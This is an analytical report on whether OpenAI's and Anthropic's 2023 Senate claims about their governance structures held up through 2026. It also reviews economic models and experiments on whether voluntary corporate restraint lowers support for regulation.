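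The charity still formally controls OpenAI, and even the company's critics accept this. In a 2026 Fortune commentary, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, warned prospective shareholders that a charity ultimately controls the company. Witnesses for OpenAI and Microsoft told the Oakland court the same thing. Zico Kolter, the director who concentrates on safety, said nobody had interfered with his work since he joined in 2024. It is less clear how independent the directors are of Altman, whom they oversee. Molo pointed out that Altman is chief executive of both the charity and the company, and asked him whether he could fire himself. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman at first avoided answering, then said he had "no present intent" to do so.

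### Independence from Microsoft

In May 2023 Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, as Altman said. When he returned as chief executive that November, OpenAI gave Microsoft a board observer, who could attend meetings and see the papers but not vote. Altman's claim remained literally true, but a senator who had taken it to mean that Microsoft was absent from board meetings would then have been wrong. Microsoft gave up the observer role in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

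Microsoft's financial position has become more conventional. Before the October 2025 recapitalisation, it was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits up to a cap. It now owns ordinary shares, which at the time of the recapitalisation made up about 27% of the company, slightly more than the nonprofit's 26%. OpenAI has since sold new shares, which will have reduced both figures somewhat. Microsoft still does not elect OpenAI's directors, so Altman's 2023 argument, that Microsoft could not control OpenAI because the nonprofit did, still holds as a matter of law.

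Altman's related assurance about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has held up less well. He told the senators that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI technologies, and Microsoft's license then excluded AGI. The agreement that accompanied the recapitalisation extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and included models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. It also required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. An outside panel is arguably a better judge than a board with an interest in the answer. But AGI, the most valuable technology OpenAI might build, is no longer reserved for the nonprofit in the way Altman described.

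### The profit cap and what was left for the nonprofit

The caps existed in May 2023 and were binding, so this claim was accurate too. Altman left out the multiples and how easily the parties could loosen the caps. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles about every four years, and one set at ten times an investment reaches 62 times after a decade. The nonprofit would still have received any returns above the cap, but the returns needed before it received anything would have risen every year.

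On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed to abolish the caps. Under that plan, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control, receive shares at a price set with help from independent financial advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Neither of the central claims of 2023 would have remained true under this plan.

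On 5 May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control but that the profit caps would still be removed. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it seemed one company might dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. On 8 May he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

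| | As described in May 2023 | Plan of December 2024 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit fully controls the for-profit arm | Nonprofit gives up control | Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them |
| Returns to investors and employees | Capped by contract | Uncapped ordinary shares | Uncapped ordinary shares |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the caps | Shares at an independently advised price | About 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
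| Microsoft | Capped profit share, no board seat | To be negotiated | About 27%, no board seat |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | To be negotiated with Microsoft | Microsoft's license runs to 2032 and covers models built after AGI |

OpenAI argues that the nonprofit ended up better off. Altman testified in Oakland that the Foundation had become one of the wealthiest charities in the world, and that he did not believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. He hoped that "as OpenAI continues to do well, the nonprofit will do even better" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

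Whether he is right depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps limited investors and employees to a total of C, and the company is eventually worth V. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would receive V − C, or roughly nothing if V is smaller than C. Under the new one, it has about 0.26V, ignoring later share sales and its right to extra shares. The old arrangement would therefore have given the nonprofit more only if V is greater than about 1.35 times C.

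OpenAI never published C, the total payout allowed under the old caps, so this example assumes it was $1 trillion. At the $852 billion valuation that Ortutay and O'Brien give for OpenAI in May 2026, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old arrangement and gets about $220 billion under the new one. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old arrangement and $1.3 trillion under the new one. At about that valuation, its right to extra shares would start to narrow the gap.

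So Altman's argument is sound for most futures that an investor would consider likely. But the caps were meant for an unlikely future in which AGI produces far more wealth than any company ever has. Brockman had this case in mind when he told the House in 2018 about the value of 100 Microsofts. The nonprofit exchanged a claim on most of that wealth for a large sum now. A sensible charity might accept such a trade, particularly if investors would not put up the money otherwise. Backers led by SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025. Still, the trade differs from what Altman promised in his written testimony.

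### Anthropic's claim and the record of its Trust

Amodei had claimed much less in July 2023, and his claim has held up better. He told the senators that Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, which it was and still is. He did not cite the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had not yet elected anyone.

The Trust elected its first director, Confluent co-founder Jay Kreps, in May 2024. He joined Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi on a board of four. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in 2025, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in 2026. By elimination, the Trust's other current choice is Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Trump. Kreps left in May 2026, so in October one of the Trust's four seats was vacant and its directors made up only half of the sitting board.

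The trustees have changed almost completely too. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, which he runs, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical forum post. Both men had worked on AI risk. Of the five original trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. The newer trustees are Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic described the Trust as "an independent body that works to hold Anthropic to its mission" when it announced Bernanke's appointment. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair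 given who the trustees are.

There is no public case of the Trust's directors overruling management, so nobody knows how the Trust would fare in a crisis like OpenAI's. The forum post complained early on that Anthropic had neither shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked nor published the details of their power to change it.

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 gives outside investors very little veto power. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and Anthropic warns buyers of the public Class A shares in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, and that its votes are divided in the same proportions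 as the public vote if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use them. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, had reported a critique from Harvard Law in June, before these terms were public.

Anthropic has protected its mission from Wall Street mainly by giving power to its founders. The founders cannot choose the Trust's directors by themselves. But if Mowshowitz is right that they can overrule the Trust together with employees, they would probably do it through the new Class E stock, because it gives employees a vote only on a few limited matters. The founders would still need the staff to agree, but that is a weaker check than an independent body whose powers insiders could not change.

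The Trust's majority was meant to limit insiders' influence over the board, but in one respect it has increased that influence. Under Nasdaq rules, the majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee, as Reuters reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

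The founders' special share ends if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which works from the final prospectus, says Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. The Trust would still have its right to appoint directors after that, and would have no comparable rival. This may not happen for decades, so for now a legislator who hears that an independent trust controls Anthropic's board should also ask about the founders.

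### What a senator could have checked in 2023

Some of the claims were easy to check. OpenAI's nonprofit had to publish annual tax returns listing its directors and their pay, though the returns appear a year or more late. Anyone could order the charters of both companies from Delaware and confirm that one was a nonprofit and the other a public benefit corporation. Kennedy could have found out about the Y Combinator fund by adding "directly or indirectly" to his question, and any senator could have asked in writing for a list of Altman's investments in companies that dealt with OpenAI.

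The terms that mattered most were in private contracts. Delaware requires a limited partnership to file only a short certificate, so the public could not see the caps, the formula by which they might grow, or Microsoft's rights. The Trust's agreement was not public either. Anthropic, a private company, filed nothing with the securities regulator. As late as July 2026, Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings that year that mentioned Anthropic, all by others. The subcommittee could have asked both companies for the documents and voted on a subpoena if they refused.

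Even complete answers would have described only the position in 2023. No general rule requires witnesses to correct testimony that later becomes outdated. OpenAI could lose its independent majority, admit a Microsoft observer and raise or abolish the caps without telling the senators who had heard the testimony. Before it could restructure, it did need to satisfy two attorneys general, who, unlike the subcommittee, had the power to object. Since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Anthropic has had to report changes to its charter and board to the Securities and Exchange Commission, generally within four business days, in public filings that Senate staff can read.

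## Why voluntary restraint might prevent a law: the economic models

Even an accurate structure claim affects the law only if it leads someone who would have campaigned or voted for a law to decide that the law is no longer worth the effort. Economists have modeled this decision, mostly with polluting factories in mind. They call a firm's voluntary restraint "self-regulation" and say that it "forestalls" a law if it prevents, delays or weakens that law.

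*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that political campaigns are expensive. Before they can lobby for a law, people have to learn how a harm affects them, find others who agree and settle on what to ask for. If firms voluntarily provide most of what the law would have given them, people may decide that the rest is not worth a campaign.

### The order of moves

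The model has three stages, which the 1998 working-paper version sets out in full:

1. Firms choose how much to restrain themselves, which may be not at all. Whatever they choose is binding.
2. Consumers, who buy the firms' product but dislike the pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to organize. If they do, both sides lobby and the government decides how much further restraint to require. If they don't, there is no law.
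3. Firms compete to sell their product under whatever restraint now applies.

Let V be the voluntary restraint, M the further restraint that a law would add, m what each supporter would spend on lobbying, and f each supporter's share of the cost of getting organized. U is how well off a supporter is with a given amount of restraint. Supporters stay out of politics if

U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − m − f.

Forestalling the law must also leave the firms with more profit than they would make by offering nothing and fighting it.

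The outcome depends heavily on f, the cost to a law's supporters of organizing. If f is very high, they won't organize even without voluntary restraint, so firms offer none. As f falls, firms have to offer more. If f is low enough, the necessary restraint may cost firms more than a political fight would, so they stop offering any. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that governments could make consumers worse off by subsidizing groups that lobby for them.

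Firms also find it harder to forestall a law when they act separately, because each would like its rivals to bear the cost of restraint while it shares the benefit. A firm will still do its part if the law would otherwise pass, so some restraint can survive, but forestalling the law then works over a narrower range of organizing costs. The paper therefore favors letting an industry agree on pollution limits without antitrust prosecution.

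### An illustration in numbers

Suppose a law is worth 10 to its supporters and a campaign for it costs them 3. The campaign would leave them with 7, so they would have no reason to run it if voluntary restraint were worth 7 or more to them. The table shows what happens if that restraint covers only part of the industry or might not last.

| Restraint on offer | Worth to supporters | What the law would still add | Campaign costing 3 |
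|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | Goes ahead |
| Whole industry, certain to last | 7 | 3 | Stops |
| A quarter of the industry, certain to last | 1.75 | 8.25 | Goes ahead |
| Whole industry, even chance of lasting | 3.5 | 6.5 | Goes ahead |
| A quarter of the industry, even chance of lasting | About 0.9 | About 9.1 | Goes ahead |

A voluntary effort's breadth is the share of the industry that joins it, and its depth is how far it goes beyond current law. In this example, a firm with a quarter of the industry can't make up for its limited breadth by adding depth. Even if its restraint were as strict as the proposed law, it would be worth only 2.5 to supporters, and the law would still add 7.5. Restraint that strict would have to cover 70% of the industry to stop the campaign.

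Less restraint is needed if the campaign was already barely worthwhile. If it costs 9 instead of 3, restraint worth 1 is enough. Weak restraint can therefore prevent a law, but only if the law's supporters were already close to giving up.

### When everyone gains

Maxwell and colleagues prove that forestalling a law can leave both firms and consumers better off than if the firms had done nothing and the consumers had fought for the law. This happens when lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

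The firms' gain is obvious, since they wouldn't forestall otherwise. Consumers gain because voluntary restraint would also have helped them in a fight. Any law would come on top of what firms had already done, so the total would be higher, and consumers would spend less on lobbying. Firms offer just enough to make consumers indifferent between accepting and fighting from this improved position. Accepting must therefore be better than fighting from nothing. (The numerical illustration leaves this out, so there supporters end up with 7 whether they campaign or not.)

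The comparison is with the law that consumers could have won, which in the model is weaker than the ideal one. Consumers outnumber firms, so they have a worse problem with members who leave the lobbying to others. In a later survey, *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Environment*, Lyon and Maxwell (2007) concluded that companies' voluntary environmental efforts are not guaranteed to make society better off.

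The original paper also tests whether the threat of a law makes firms restrain themselves. US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them. Releases relative to industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council. One additional member per thousand residents was associated with releases about 5% below the average. These results support the model's account of why firms act, but they don't show that restraint prevented any law, which is the part that matters for AI companies.

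### Whether a mission structure counts as restraint

In the pollution model, voluntary restraint is cleaner production, which consumers value for its own sake. Putting a charity in charge of an AI company, by contrast, changes who makes the decisions without itself making any AI system safer. It is worth something to supporters of a law only if the new decision-makers would at some point choose differently. Suppose a law is worth 10 to its supporters, and they see a one in five chance that OpenAI's directors would impose restraint that is just as good. The structure is then worth 2 to them, and they still have 8 to gain from the law.

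A mission structure also covers only one company. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, voluntary programs reduced demand for regulation most when every company in the industry joined. Covering one company may matter more if most of the danger comes from one or two leading developers. That argument had some force for OpenAI in May 2023, but it weakened as competitors caught up, and Altman gave their arrival as a reason to drop the profit caps.

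The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are closer to what the model describes, because they concerned conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts 15 companies that made them. But according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI companies report on their own voluntary commitments without outside verification and revise them unilaterally.

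In the forestalling model, restraint has no strategic effect unless it is binding. Maxwell and colleagues give three examples of how a firm could bind itself. It could build cleaner technology into its factories, tie its image irrevocably to restraint through advertising, or sell an environmental group the right to decide how the firm logs a forest.

Nonprofit control looks most like the sale to the environmental group, since OpenAI's investors accepted that somebody else would have the final say. But OpenAI's nonprofit was less of an outsider than an environmental group. Its board included the company's chief executive, and in 2025 it exchanged its claim on returns above the caps for shares. The two attorneys general came closest to being outsiders with a veto, and their powers come from charity law and existed before OpenAI did. Supporters of an AI law in 2023 would have been right to give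 the caps less weight because they might not last.

They would also have struggled to work out what the caps were worth. In the model, consumers see exactly how much restraint firms have adopted, but the size of OpenAI's caps and the terms for changing them were in private contracts. Cautious supporters would assume the worst, while trusting ones might overrate the structure, in which case the model's result that everyone gains no longer holds. If they think the structure is worth 7 when it is worth 2, they give up a campaign that would have left them with 7 and get 2.

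The forestalling model therefore predicts that a company's claim about its structure will have little effect on well-informed people who badly want a law. The claim could matter more to people who overrate the structure or who were nearly ready to give up on a law. It should make no difference where supporters had no chance of getting a law anyway.

The models predict the effects of voluntary restraint, so they can hold even if a company never meant to prevent a law. OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015, a year before what was described as Congress's first hearing on AI, so they can hardly have done it to stop a bill.

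### Delay and gridlock

A law can also arrive late, which the three-stage model can't show because supporters decide only once. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model a contest over time among a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a government that can regulate it. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

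Who gains depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts. Activists benefit from having boycotts and self-regulation available, and firms lose. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to forestall regulation. Firms then benefit and activists lose, unlike in the result where everyone gains.

For AI companies, this suggests that a claim about mission structure is most useful when officials are seriously considering a rule, because it may delay the rule. If officials are doing nothing, a company has more reason to aim the claim at customers, staff and campaigners. In July 2023 Senator Hawley complained that he had seen no movement on meaningful technology legislation, which suggests that Congress was closer to doing nothing, despite its hearings. Delay is hard to detect afterwards because legislators rarely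 record a decision to wait.

*Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) models the legislature using a gridlock interval, a range of policies that a legislature can't change because enough members will block any move away from them. If an industry's conduct is outside that range, legislators can agree on a stricter law. The firm therefore restrains itself until it reaches the edge of the range, where the legislators who control the agenda can no longer get a bill through.

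The firm can also lobby to reduce how much restraint it needs, so lobbying and self-regulation are substitutes. Activists respond by drawing attention to the issue among the constituents of the legislators whose votes decide the outcome. This makes lobbying more expensive, so the firm lobbies less and restrains itself more.

In this model, a company's claim about its mission structure would have to persuade the deciding legislators that the industry's conduct was already acceptable to them. Impressing a senator whose vote was never in doubt would not affect the outcome. If Congress was too divided to pass any AI law, the industry's conduct was already inside the gridlock interval, and companies needed no unusual structure to keep it there.

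### Restraint that invites a law

Some companies ask for stricter rules, which is hard to explain if they restrain themselves to avoid such rules. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) offers an explanation in which restraint makes a law more likely.

In one model, two firms can use either a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. The government wants what is best for society but doesn't know how much the clean technology costs, and it expects the cost to be too high to justify requiring it. The firms know the cost, and one can use the technology more cheaply than the other. That firm switches before any rule requires it, at its own expense. The government infers that the technology is affordable and requires both firms to use it. Both firms' costs rise, but the rival's rise more, so the more efficient firm ends up better off.

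One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows why the efficient firm can't convince the government just by saying that the clean technology is affordable. Profits are scaled so that each firm earns 100 per period without a rule. If the technology is expensive, a rule raises the efficient firm's profit to about 127 and cuts its rival's to about 14. The efficient firm therefore wants the rule even when the technology is expensive, and would call the technology cheap either way. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because the firm spends nothing to make it, so the government learns nothing from it.

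A firm's early switch can give the government information about the technology's cost. When the technology is expensive, the efficient firm loses about 44 by switching before its rival has to, then gains about 27 more per period once a rule is in place. Bluffing this way is profitable only if the time after the rule counts for more than about 1.65 times as much as the time before it. Below that threshold, the government can take an early switch as a reliable sign of low cost. Above it, the firm may sometimes switch early even when costs are high, and the government may impose a rule that does more harm than good.

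Denicolò calls his conditions restrictive and doesn't claim they explain most voluntary restraint. He does find that they fit the oil company Arco well. Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California to base its standards on it. Arco supported the resulting rules, which took effect in 1996, while the industry's association opposed them. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, so Arco may well have gained at its rivals' expense.

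In 2023, Altman seemed to act more like Arco than like a firm trying to prevent a law. He asked for licensing and safety tests, and OpenAI's months of work on GPT-4 before its release could signal that testing is affordable.

In this model, OpenAI's structure could signal only that AI companies can afford such structures. Hearing about it should therefore make officials more willing to require profit caps or independent trustees at every AI company. The rules that Sam Altman proposed to Senator Kennedy would have required neither.

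But OpenAI later abolished the caps, explaining that it needed to raise capital, which gave officials reason to think that a cap was too expensive for a leading AI company. Anthropic's share offering suggests that a trust, at least, is not too expensive, because investors bought the shares even though trustees could elect several directors.

The distinction between a costly act and cheap talk also applies to Altman's remark about equity. Forgoing shares in a company worth tens of billions of dollars is expensive, so officials could learn something about his motives from it. But saying he had forgone them cost him nothing, so Kennedy would have needed to check the claim before treating it as a signal.

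### Higher demands on firms that call themselves responsible

Regulators may also demand more of a company that presents itself as responsible than of its competitors. Lyon and Maxwell, who helped develop the forestalling model, published a model of this effect in 2016.

A regulator might ask more of a firm that has announced a commitment to a public mission, because the announcement suggests that the firm will accept more. Suppose an ordinary firm will fight any demand that costs it more than 4, while a firm committed to a public mission will accept demands costing up to 7. A regulator who can't tell them apart and wants to avoid a fight asks both for 4. Once the second firm has announced its commitment, the regulator can ask it for 7.

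Ambec and Coria (2019), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, study a related problem. A regulator taxes pollution and learns from firms' responses which of them can clean up cheaply. The regulator then tightens the standard faster for those firms, which gives them a reason to hide their low costs. Economists call this a ratchet effect.

A company that says its mission comes before profit similarly gives an official an opening to ask for terms that an ordinary company would refuse, and the official can quote the company's own words if it objects. This works best for officials who deal with one company at a time and have something it needs. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring, may be an example. A legislature has less opportunity because its laws usually apply to a whole class of companies. A company that expected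 such demands would therefore talk about its mission more freely to a Senate committee than to an attorney general.

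## Experiments on whether voluntary restraint lowers support for regulation

The forestalling model depends on the assumption that people want a law less once firms have voluntarily done part of what it would require. Stanford researchers Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested that assumption on activists, ordinary voters and government officials. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* is probably the most direct evidence on whether private restraint reduces officials' support for a law. It concerns tuna and plastic packaging rather than AI, but one result is directly relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic. Voluntary programs lost much of their effect on officials as soon as a few companies stayed out.

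### Six environmental programs

Respondents first read short arguments for and against a strict federal rule, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna, and said whether the government should adopt it. The researchers then described a voluntary program that went beyond current law and asked again. In one scenario every company joined the program, while in another half joined and the rest did nothing. Some respondents read about a demanding program and others about a modest one. *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2018) gives the wording for all six issues.

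| Proposed federal rule | Shallow voluntary program | Deep voluntary program |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Require 60 miles per gallon from all new cars by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2020 | Label them from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides, which may kill bees | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to farmers whose crops attract bees |
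| Ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Ban wind turbines where birds might be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

The researchers based these levels on current law and what companies were already doing. Closing 20% of the tuna's waters, the shallow option, would still have been a big change, because only 2% to 3% of the world's oceans were closed to tuna fishing. The shallow fuel program was much closer to existing rules.

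In every case the voluntary program is much weaker than the proposed rule. For genetically modified food, the program is a label, while the rule is a ban. A fall in support therefore means that people stopped supporting a strict rule in return for a much weaker voluntary measure. But someone who no longer wanted a ban might still have favored a milder law, and the question gave them no way to say so.

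The activists came from two sources. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to its action alerts, and 2,374 completed the survey in late 2013. The researchers also cosponsored an online petition on climate change and wrote to 10,710 of the people who signed it, of whom 16% clicked through. They also surveyed a sample of the US public and two samples of government officials (923 and 608 people), most of them local.

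### How officials responded

The researchers measured support for the rule on a scale from 0 to 100. Officials were lukewarm before they heard about any voluntary program, averaging 39.

| Sample | Who joined the program | Change in officials' support |
|---|---|---|
| 923 officials | All companies, deep program | −11 |
| 923 officials | All companies, shallow program | −9 |
| 923 officials | Half the companies | None detectable |
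| 608 officials | All companies | −13 |
| 608 officials | 95% of companies | −8 |
| 608 officials | 75% of companies | −5 |

The share of companies taking part affected support for regulation far more than how much the program restricted them. Moving from the shallow program to the deep one, which in the tuna case meant closing twice as much water to fishing, lowered support by only another 2 points. When only half the companies took part instead of all of them, the program no longer lowered support.

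The second sample shows how quickly the effect shrinks. If officials had given credit in proportion to the number of companies taking part, 95% participation would have lowered support by about 12 points and 75% by about 10. The actual figures were 8 and 5. (The gap between those two is small for a sample of 608 and could partly be chance, but the drop from 13 to 5 is harder to dismiss.)

One likely reason is that a law would still change what the holdouts do. Holdouts can also undercut the companies that joined, which makes a rule for everyone look fairer to those companies. But some of the difference may come from how the researchers asked. The half-participation scenario told people that the other companies were doing nothing, which drew attention to them. Each person also saw only one level of depth, and without a comparison, few people know whether 20% of the tuna's waters is a lot.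 The difference between all companies and half of them is easier to judge.

Senators who heard about OpenAI's profit cap were in a similar position, and worse off in one way, because Altman gave no figure for it in his testimony. If people can't judge how strict an arrangement is, a company gains little from an unusually strict one, and a weak one may reassure them almost as well.

Modest programs made activists and the public, like officials, less likely to want the strict rule, most clearly when the whole industry joined. The activists' response is more surprising, because they had already given money, joined a group or signed a petition. It also matters most for the forestalling model, which depends on activists giving up.

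### When a company's example raises support for a law

Northwestern law professors Dana and Nadler (2019) found that announced changes in corporate practice can also increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's politics. Their two studies, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, examined how the public reacts when companies adopt a contested practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs, and someone then proposes a law requiring it. People might take the announcement as a sign that the problem is serious enough for a law, or they might conclude that business is already dealing with it.

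This finding can be reconciled with the Stanford results because the two teams asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz paired each voluntary program with a rule that went much further, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies had already chosen to do. The American Bar Foundation's description of the project *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* raises the same question using McDonald's and a ban on cages for hens. If McDonald's can manage without eggs from caged hens, it is harder to argue that a ban would ruin other companies. By contrast, a soft drink company's use of 30% recycled plastic is not evidence that it could do without plastic bottles.

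People's starting knowledge also differed. Everyone in the Stanford experiments had read about the problem, with arguments on both sides, before hearing of any voluntary program, so the program couldn't alert them to the problem. In ordinary life, a person may first hear of an issue from a company's announcement.

A Swiss experiment supports the Stanford side. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a national referendum on how far the state should regulate what companies do in other countries, so it concerned a choice that voters really faced. Its title states the result. Both effects can occur, but neither seems to hold for every law and every audience.

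This has the same implication for AI companies as Denicolò's signaling model. OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 could raise support for a law requiring such tests, but its control by a nonprofit could raise support only for a law requiring that structure.

### What executives say and whether officials will meet them

Altman's Senate appearance was also a chief executive's attempt to persuade politicians in person. In *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism*, Poliquin and Hou (2023) ran two experiments on how politicians respond to such attempts, using 514 elected officials from American counties, townships and municipalities. They collected the answers in spring 2023, around the time of Altman's first hearing, and *Organization Science* published the paper in 2025.

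In one experiment, half the officials read that Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, supported a national register of police misconduct and stricter standards for warrants that let police enter without knocking. The message mentioned that the member companies employed 20 million people. Average support for the two reforms on a five-point scale was the same in both groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. On a scale from 0 to 100, that interval is about 4.5 points either way, so an effect as large as the 9 to 13 points that industry-wide programs produced is very unlikely. Democrats moved slightly towards the reforms and Republicans slightly away, but both shifts were small enough to be due to chance.

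Poliquin and Hou's other experiment asked officials to imagine that a large company was thinking of opening a facility in their area and that its chief executive wanted to meet them. Half also read that the executive had been outspoken on social issues and had taken positions most local people found objectionable. This had a large effect:

- Willingness to meet the executive privately fell by 1.11 points on a five-point scale.
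- Willingness to argue publicly for the company to come fell by 1.14 points.
- Among officials who liked big business, average willingness to meet was 4.3 without the warning and 3.0 with it. Among those who disliked big business it was 3.4 and 2.8.

So an executive's reputation affected whether officials would deal with him at all, but the executives' opinions did not change officials' views on policy. Senator Booker's behavior in May 2023 fits this fairly well. He warmed to Altman because of OpenAI's structure but still wanted enforceable rules at the end of the hearing.

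The parallel is incomplete because Poliquin and Hou tested only the effect of a bad reputation, not whether officials would be more willing to meet an executive they admired. They cite a 2015 study by Timothy Werner, which found that corporate social responsibility gave firms more access to lawmakers. If a mission structure earns a company similar credit, its main benefit would be more meetings, where the company could try to influence a bill in ways that no survey would measure.

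The null result on police reform may also understate Altman's potential influence on policymakers. Banks and airlines have no special knowledge of policing, whereas Altman was talking about his own industry. In *How Policymakers Respond to CEO Activism* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), a summary of their work, Poliquin and Hou acknowledge that chief executives may be influential on business matters. But executives who speak about their own industry also have an obvious financial motive, so a claim to hold no equity could matter more for an AI executive than for an airline executive discussing the police.

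### One company's structure

Judging by the Stanford results, one company's mission structure will do very little to reduce officials' support for an AI law. The researchers could not detect an effect even when half the companies in an industry took part. OpenAI was one of several leading developers in 2023, and competitors such as Google and Meta had no comparable arrangement.

A sample of 923 could miss a fall of a point or two, so the effect may not have been zero. But even a generous estimate is small. If support for regulation fell in exact proportion to the share of the industry taking part, which it did not, and OpenAI made up a quarter of the industry, its structure would lower support by about 3 points, a quarter of the 13-point fall that full participation produced. The commitments that a group of AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 look much more like the programs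 that lowered support than OpenAI's structure does.

A defender of structure claims can fairly reply that participants were told to assume companies, such as the fishing fleet, would take the voluntary steps. A mission structure is meant to make a company's promises believable by putting people in charge who won't break them for money. The experiments therefore left out the credibility that a charity's board or a group of trustees might add. In a real industry, where officials doubt what companies tell them, a structure could give a promise more weight.

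This could work only if officials believed in the structure, and the Stanford experiments do not show whether they would. None of the six programs concerned who owned a company, who chose its directors or what its chief executive earned, so none resembled OpenAI's nonprofit control or Altman's remark that he had no equity. People can picture and measure a fishing company staying out of 40% of the tuna's waters, but there is no similar quantity for nonprofit control.

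Even if the structure made OpenAI's promises more believable, it would not do the same for competitors' promises. An official who trusted OpenAI completely would still see restraint by only one company, which is the narrow case.

The effect on members of Congress could be smaller or larger than the surveys found. Most of the officials surveyed were local, and they were asked about federal rules on which they had no vote, so their answers had no consequences for them. Senators answer to party leaders, donors and voters, so a small change of opinion is less likely to decide what they do. On the other hand, respondents read only a few sentences about unnamed companies, while senators met Altman privately and then questioned him in public, and several came away impressed by his sincerity. A short written scenario can't reproduce those encounters, and claims about a company's structure may have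 most of their effect there.

### Experiments and surveys on AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an AI company's voluntary commitments or structure change support for an AI law. The closest is a study of how people want governments to regulate AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In this conjoint experiment, people chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of each feature. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally.

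People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government regulation to self-regulation by firms, but this preference was only about a quarter as large. It came from respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall were indifferent between the two.

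People in this study cared much more about what the rules were for than about who was in charge of them. A company with a public mission might therefore win some support for regulating itself, because it in effect tells people that it shares their aim and can be trusted with the authority. But in these proposals, self-regulation meant regulation by technology firms in general. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether people would feel differently about a firm under a charity's control, or whether firms' existing restraint made a law seem less necessary.

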